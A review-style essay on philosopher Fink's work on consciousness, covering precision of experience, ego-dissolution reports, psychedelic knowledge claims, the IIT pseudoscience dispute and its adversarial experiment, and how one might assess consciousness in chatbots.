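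Block (2015), in *Solely Generic Phenomenology*, replies that he never ruled out unspecific experience. An impressionist can paint a hand without settling how many fingers it has, and you may see a distant object as red without seeing its shade. He denies only that the details are unconscious in these particular experiments. He also sees no contradiction in one experience having a separate precision for each property it presents. This seems a good answer to Fink's dilemma, since a photograph can be sharp in colour and blurred in outline. But Block still has to show which properties an experience really presents, which he thinks requires experiments rather than reflection.

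Representationists have other replies. *Against Block on Attention and Mental Paint* argues that Block gives too little support for his principle that an experience in which two things look the same is less phenomenally precise than one in which they look different. Jung (2026), in *Beyond Veridicality*, proposes that content includes the role attention plays in guiding action, so two experiences that differ in attention can differ in content without either being an illusion.

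Fink considers whether people experience exact shades but introspect only coarsely, and so judge the shade cayenne66 to be "red". He concludes that introspection can't tell us whether the experience or our access to it is imprecise, and he knows of no other evidence that would decide. Block adds a further difficulty: people may be unable to tell colour A from B, or B from C, yet able to tell A from C. Perhaps A and B look slightly different, but nobody can notice. If so, some differences in experience will never appear in anyone's reports.

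### Reporting an experience without a self

Some people say they have experienced ego dissolution, in which they were no one, while on psychedelics, meditating or in psychosis. Elyn Saks, a law professor with schizophrenia, describes a childhood episode in which her mind felt like a sandcastle washing away, while her father noticed nothing. Such reports are most of the evidence that ego dissolution occurs, because scientists have not agreed on a brain marker for it.

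Thomas Metzinger has pointed out that the reports seem to undermine themselves. If no self was there, who is remembering the episode? In *Look who's talking!* (2020), Fink traces the paradox to three assumptions:

- Each person has only one self, or one mechanism for referring to themselves.
- Whenever this mechanism is working, it produces a feeling of self.
- In ego dissolution, the feeling of self stops.

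Together they imply that the mechanism was off during the episode, but without it the person could not have registered the experience as their own.

Fink doesn't think all the reports are figures of speech, delusions or lies told to seem enlightened, though some may be. Figures of speech wouldn't explain why people describe the episodes in such detail, or in private diaries. The reports are also strikingly alike, whereas delusions tend to differ from person to person. And psychiatric patients, who make such reports too, gain no status from them.

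Fink argues that reports of total ego dissolution can't be defended by supposing that the person had no self during the episode and worked out afterwards that it must have happened to them. You might remember that someone knocked over a lamp at a party, learn that it was you, and later "remember" doing it. Once a memory includes you, you can't tell whether you were in the original experience or were added later. Total ego dissolution may still happen, but a report can't establish that it did. Fink considers three readings that each avoid the paradox by giving up one of the assumptions.

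On the first reading, people have several feelings of self, such as a feeling of owning a body and a feeling of being the one who thinks. Someone can lose one of these and still tell whose experience it is through another. Fink develops this reading from earlier work by Raphaël Millière, who separates several forms of self-consciousness but does not endorse the reading. It fits cases where only part of the sense of self is lost. Fink objects that it posits several selves and still has to explain why we normally feel like one person. He also notes that Saks wrote of losing "the" centre, but her use of the definite article seems weak evidence against the reading.

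In ego expansion, the feeling of self continues and spreads until it takes in everything the person is conscious of. "Self" then no longer contrasts with anything, so "there was no self" and "everything was me" become equally natural descriptions. Some meditators report that their bodily space grew or lost its edges. Fink suggests that what people say depends on where their attention was. Someone absorbed in the veins of a leaf misses the expansion, later fails to find the self in its usual place, and concludes that it has gone, while someone attending to their own body notices it growing. If he is right, people trained to attend to themselves should report boundlessness more often, which could be tested.

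The third reading is that nobody ever had a feeling of self. On this reading, we talk as if we did because grammar requires an "I" and because we have to keep track of who believes what in conversation. During the episode, people notice that they never had such a feeling, which changes their beliefs but not their experience. Fink enjoys the irony of meditating for thousands of hours to discover something that was always true, but he thinks ego expansion is the most likely explanation.

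Coseru (2024), in *Can There Be Something It Is Like to Be No One*, defends the rival view that experience has a subjective dimension even during drug-induced ego dissolution. He argues that if such a state had no subjective features, there would be nothing it is like to be in it. Fink agrees that experience usually has a point of view but denies that having one makes the experience feel like one's own. In the film *Being John Malkovich*, for example, people see the world through Malkovich's eyes without taking themselves to be him.

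On Fink's preferred reading, someone who says their self vanished has noticed a real change but misdescribed it. He also argues that only one of these readings can be true, because the feeling of self is too basic to vary much between people. That is hard to reconcile with his 2018 paper. If variation can explain why philosophers disagree about their experience, it might also explain why some people lose a feeling of self, others feel it expand, and Hume never had one. Fink would need a reason to think that experience varies in the respects philosophers dispute but not in this one.

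### What psychedelics can teach

After such an episode, people often draw conclusions about the world as well as their own minds. Someone who felt at one with the universe may conclude that they really are at one with it. In *On acid empiricism*, Fink (2024) examines the view behind this step. Empiricists hold that all knowledge of the world comes from experience, and acid empiricists add that psychedelic experience can be a source of it. Fink finds the view common among people who use psychedelics and thinks it may explain why some of them move towards anti-naturalism or panpsychism, the view that everything has some form of mind.

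An acid empiricist can fairly ask why sober experience should count as evidence and psychedelic experience shouldn't. One answer is that we can check what we see against touch, instruments and other people, but we can't check the feeling that everything is conscious in a comparable way. Fink rejects drawing metaphysical conclusions from psychedelic experiences but thinks they can still be useful, because they challenge assumptions we normally don't notice. Someone who loses their normal sense of time may reasonably stop assuming that experience must present time in the usual way, without concluding that time is unreal.

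Fink took an earlier version of this position in a 2022 article listed on his PhilPeople page, *Psychedelics Favour Understanding Rather Than Knowledge*, where he separates discovering an idea from justifying it. A drug may give you a new idea about your marriage, but you still need some other reason to believe it. Fink was discussing a book by the philosopher Chris Letheby, who partly disagrees with him. In *Self and Knowledge in Psychedelic Therapy* (2022), Letheby is sympathetic to the proposal about understanding but criticises some of Fink's arguments that psychedelics cannot justify beliefs. Letheby's side looks strongest for beliefs about oneself. If you feel grief on the drug that you had been avoiding for years, the feeling is some evidence that you are grieving, though it is not evidence about whether the universe has a mind.

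## The pseudoscience dispute and claims about machine consciousness

IIT's proponents also reason from experience to claims about the world, though not from drug experiences, and some of their conclusions are just as surprising. The open letter calling the theory pseudoscience appeared online on 15 September 2023, with 124 signatories.

### The letter and the replies

The letter followed news coverage that June of an experiment testing IIT against global neuronal workspace theory. According to the workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a network of neurons, especially in the prefrontal cortex, broadcasts it across the brain. With the first results, Koch also lost a 1998 bet with Chalmers that someone would find a specific signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science* reports that some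 researchers disliked seeing IIT presented as a leading theory, and that this prompted the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau and his co-authors to draft the letter.

Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* reprints long passages of the letter. The signatories argued that the experimenters had tested only "idiosyncratic predictions" with no real logical connection to the theory's core. They also objected to the theory's implication that an inactive grid of connected logic gates could be conscious, possibly more so than a person, and that a very early human fetus or an organoid, a small piece of tissue grown in a dish, could be conscious too. They thought the pseudoscience label should apply until someone can test the theory as a whole, though they did not claim that IIT lacks intellectual merit. Part of their worry was practical, because beliefs about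 what is conscious affect the care of coma patients and debates about abortion and the regulation of AI.

The letter does not clearly define pseudoscience. Lau suggested that the word applies to something with little scientific support that masquerades as well established. Some of his co-authors were more concerned that nobody can test IIT's core assumptions. IIT's proponents could answer the first charge by being more modest in public, but that would not answer the second. Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues (2025) pressed the second charge in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*, published in *Nature Neuroscience*, arguing that the theory's core claims are untestable even in principle. Their co-authors include Sebastián, the critic of structuralism.

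Chalmers thinks IIT has many problems, but he compared the label to "dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute". He expected policymakers to conclude that all consciousness research is pseudoscience. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who is not a proponent of IIT, thinks its core claims are harder to test than those of other theories because it is more ambitious. But he thinks researchers can test some of its predictions about neural activity. Liad Mudrik, who co-led the experiment, replied that "we managed to falsify one of its predictions". Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) return to the pseudoscience charge in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness* and look for positive lessons in the dispute.

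IIT's proponents were less conciliatory. According to The New York Times (2025), they wrote that the letter had "much fervor and little fact". In *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues say that IIT accounts for consciousness in testable terms. They blame the accusation of pseudoscience on a crisis in computational functionalism, the view that a system is conscious because of the computations it performs, whatever it is made of. Even if they are right about their critics' motives, that doesn't show that the core of the theory is testable.

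The two sides still work together. Cleeremans, who had co-written the *Nature Neuroscience* comment, and Mudrik and Seth, who opposed the pseudoscience label, reviewed the state of the field in *Consciousness science* (2025).

### What the experiment found

Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) published the full results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Proponents of both theories, including Tononi and Koch, agreed in advance on the predictions and on what would count as failure. Researchers committed to neither theory then collected and analysed the data. The 256 participants saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and watched for occasional targets. Most were in scanners, but 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

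IIT's proponents expect consciousness to depend mainly on the back of the cortex. They predicted that activity there would best allow a computer program to identify what people were seeing, and that adding prefrontal activity would not help. This was correct, although they had not treated it as a critical test. They also predicted that activity at the back would last as long as the image did. The results supported this too, but the evidence was rather thin, since only 25 of 657 electrodes there tracked the image's duration. Information about which way a face was turned had faded after half a second, even when the face stayed on the screen.

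The third prediction was that areas responding selectively to faces or objects would stay synchronised with early visual areas for as long as people saw the image. It failed because the synchrony was brief and occurred at lower frequencies than predicted. Ferrante and colleagues consider this the most direct challenge to IIT, though they had few electrodes in the early visual areas, with only 12 in one analysis of these connections.

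The workspace theory did no better. Its proponents expected a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it disappeared, but in the main analysis none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both.

Mudrik is therefore right that IIT's proponents made a prediction that failed. But nobody calculated Φ, and the predictions about where in the brain to look came partly from anatomy. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical or computational core of either theory is difficult to test directly. They add that theorists could respond to bad results by revising their claims about the brain and keeping the core. The signatories had a point about the experiment, but it applies to the workspace theory as well. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes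 plans to test both theories again in monkeys and mice, in which researchers can more easily record from single neurons.

### What Fink wrote about testing IIT

Fink signed neither the letter nor the 2025 comment, and he appears to have made no public statement on the charge. He submitted his paper on How-Tests on 7 December 2023, less than three months after the letter, but does not discuss the dispute in it.

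Fink does discuss how to test IIT in a footnote. He allows that Φ might be what makes a neural event a correlate of consciousness, but says it is "hardly measurable" in something as complex as a human brain. Researchers have to approximate it, and it is unclear how far a test of the approximation is a test of IIT. If they found a high approximate Φ in someone who was certainly unconscious, a defender of the theory could reply that the true Φ was low.

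He makes a similar complaint about higher-order theories, which imply that a mental state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in that state. Most neuroscientists look for these representations in the prefrontal cortex. Fink points out that they could also be in other areas that respond reliably to signals from lower sensory areas, so failing to find them in the prefrontal cortex would not refute these theories.

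Fink calls the experiment on IIT and the workspace theory a leap forward for the field. He notes that it includes tests of necessity, in which a theory loses credibility if the brain activity it predicts is missing while someone is conscious.

Fink doesn't explicitly reject the pseudoscience label in these remarks, though readers might infer that he would, since he treats IIT as one of several theories that are hard to test. But a signatory could accept everything in the footnote and see it as a reason to sign.

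### Is the difficulty peculiar to IIT?

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and former student of Tononi's, complained that the letter singled out IIT for a problem every theory has, because nobody has perfect brain scans. In *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) point out that rival theories share another problem, since they often make the same predictions. IIT and recurrent processing theory both predict that the contents of experience will be found at the back of the cortex, so finding them there cannot favour one over the other.

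Critics also have an argument aimed at IIT's core, the unfolding argument, which Adrien Doerig and colleagues published before the letter. *Conscious Causality, Observer–Observed Simultaneity, and the Problem of Time* describes it as apparently reducing the theory's central claim to absurdity. It goes roughly like this:

1. For any network with feedback that runs for a limited time, there is a network without feedback that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
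2. IIT implies that the first network may be conscious and that the second, whose Φ is zero, is not.
3. Experimenters can learn whether a system is conscious only from its outputs, such as reports and button presses.
4. So no experiment could show that IIT is right about which of the two is conscious.

Hanson and Walker (2019) compare pairs of systems of this kind in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*. They liken the system without feedback to a philosophical zombie, a being that behaves like a conscious one but has no experience.

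The third step is a strong claim. People know that they are conscious without checking their outputs, and researchers reasonably assume that other people, whose brains resemble their own, are conscious too. They can then study what happens in those brains. The argument would also count against recurrent processing theory, which also treats loops as essential, and against any other theory on which consciousness depends on how a system works inside and not just on what it does. The problem is especially bad for IIT because nobody can calculate Φ for a brain.

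The label therefore seems too strong. If pseudoscience means a theory whose core can't be tested, the label applies to much of the field. If it means a theory falsely presented as established, the complaint is about publicity. That complaint fits poorly with IIT's proponents, who agreed in advance on what would count against the theory and then co-signed a paper reporting a failure. Hoel reviewed the press coverage and found that it did not present IIT as dominant or well established.

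### Could several theories be right?

In *The multiple generator hypothesis of consciousness*, Kirkeby-Hinrup, Fink and Overgaard (2025) question the assumption that at most one theory can be right, which both the experiment and the dispute encourage. They distinguish principles, which are ways of producing consciousness, from generators, which are the physical systems that implement a principle. A mechanical clock and a quartz clock are different generators that use the same principle, since each uses something steady to drive the hands. Friction, combustion and metabolism are different principles for producing heat.

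They hypothesize that human consciousness has more than one generator, more than one principle, or both. Recurrent processing theory may already imply several generators, because loops in different sensory systems could each produce experience independently. A bolder possibility is that broadcasting information produces some experiences and self-monitoring produces others. If people also have different sets of generators, this might explain some of the variation in experience that Fink cited in his reply to sceptics about introspection.

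The main evidence for the hypothesis is that competing theories all have some experimental support. If several are right, nobody has to explain away the evidence for the others. But as Ferrante and colleagues point out, support for a theory often depends heavily on the methods researchers choose. Some of the apparent evidence for each theory may therefore come from the choice of experiment.

The hypothesis also makes research harder. Researchers often compare brain activity when someone sees an image with activity when the person misses it, and treat the difference as a clue to the correlate. Kirkeby-Hinrup and colleagues concede that such comparisons could no longer conclusively identify the correlate, because an area that makes no difference in one experiment might still generate consciousness in another.

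A more serious objection is that the hypothesis makes each theory harder to refute. Fink raised the same objection to merely sufficient correlates in 2016. The 2025 experiment counts against IIT because people saw the images without the synchrony that IIT's proponents had predicted. But if integrated information is only one way of producing consciousness, its proponents can reply that something else produced those experiences.

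*Methodological issues in consciousness research* gives higher-order theory as an example of the change. The theory makes a certain kind of thought both necessary and sufficient for consciousness. The multiple generator hypothesis keeps only the claim that it is sufficient, so a test of necessity could no longer refute the theory. If there are several principles, there may also be no single bundle of features for Fink's NCC2.0 to pick out. He and his co-authors draw neither conclusion, although they suggest re-examining the experiment's data with their hypothesis in mind.

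The hypothesis could still be true, since heat, for example, has several causes. But researchers who accept it would have to say before an experiment which generator they expect to be active, because otherwise no result could count against any theory.

### Two verdicts on one chatbot

Kirkeby-Hinrup and colleagues mention machines only briefly. They say that the more ways there are to produce consciousness, the more likely it is, other things being equal, that something besides humans has it. They add that some principles might work only in certain materials.

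In his 2024 paper, Fink treats AI consciousness as a matter for a Which-Test. Calibration is a severe problem here because a chatbot is very unlike the adult humans on whom researchers calibrated their indicators. Fink also thinks someone can probably game any indicator of consciousness, and that discussions of AI illustrate this. Even so, he does not rule out conscious machines. He says the features that make neural events correlates of consciousness, such as recurrent processing, might also occur outside brains. He also warns that if researchers treated something neural as necessary for experience, their findings could not inform work on artificial consciousness.

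An example, which is not Fink's, shows how much depends on the choice of theory. Suppose a company builds a chatbot with separate modules for vision, memory, planning and language. The modules compete to put information into a small shared store, and the information that gets in goes to every module. The company runs the program on ordinary processors.

If the workspace theory is right, and consciousness depends on the broadcast rather than on neurons, this chatbot is conscious. If IIT is right, it isn't, because the program runs on ordinary processors. If the company moved the same program to a chip with feedback loops built into the hardware, the chatbot would still be conscious under the workspace theory, and it could now be conscious under IIT too. It would still answer every question in the same words, including whether it is conscious, so talking to it could not show which theory was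 right.

A How-Test would not settle the matter either, because it presupposes a conscious subject. Fink considers it an advantage that researchers using How-Tests need not deal with "non-human (or even non-biotic) beings". Mudrik (2025) observes that theorists have dealt less thoroughly with what distinguishes one experience from another than with what distinguishes conscious from unconscious processes. How-Tests address the first question, while the dispute over the chatbot is about the second.

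Suppose researchers asked a chatbot which colours look alike, its answers formed the circle of hues, and they found a matching circle in its internal activity. A similar match in the visual area V4 was informative because the participants were people with normal colour vision looking at colours. The chatbot could have learned the circle from what people have written about colour, so you would expect a match whether or not it experiences anything. A structuralist could infer at most that if the chatbot has colour experiences, they are related to one another as ours are. This argument applies Fink's view to a case he does not discuss.

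### Indicators and self-reports

Another approach is to examine how an AI system works instead of what it says. *Can we assess phenomenal consciousness in artificial systems?* (Schlicht, 2026) describes a 2025 proposal by Patrick Butlin and colleagues to derive computational indicators of consciousness from neuroscientific theories. For the workspace theory, for example, researchers might look for a limited-capacity store whose contents go to every module.

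A chatbot could not pass such a test just by imitating conscious people, so the method addresses part of Fink's worry about gaming, though a developer could still build in the indicators on purpose. His worry about calibration remains, because the theories rest on experiments with humans. The method also suits some theories better than others. Someone who looked only for computations would get the same result for the company's two machines, even though, according to IIT, the difference between their chips is what matters. If the multiple generator hypothesis is true, a system that lacks an indicator might still produce consciousness in another way. Fink does not make these points about the method himself.

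Schlicht is more pessimistic. He argues that every marker researchers typically use for consciousness in humans and animals is absent, ambiguous or question-begging in non-biological systems. You might say, for instance, that a chatbot can't wince, that its talk of pain is ambiguous, and that counting its computations as evidence assumes that consciousness doesn't require biology.

A chatbot's statements about its own consciousness are ambiguous because it learned to write from text in which people describe their experiences, and it would probably produce similar descriptions even if it had no experiences. Developers can also train it to affirm or deny that it is conscious, so its denials are no more reliable than its claims.

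Researchers can check some of a model's reports about itself, for example by altering its internal activity and testing whether it reports the change. If it describes the change correctly without relying on clues from the conversation, it has some access to its own states. But Fink argues that as long as nobody can rule out the distinction between access and phenomenal consciousness, what we observe in others or learn from their reports is evidence only of access. His argument is about others in general. Applied to a model, it implies that even a perfectly accurate report of an internal state would leave open whether the model feels anything in that state.
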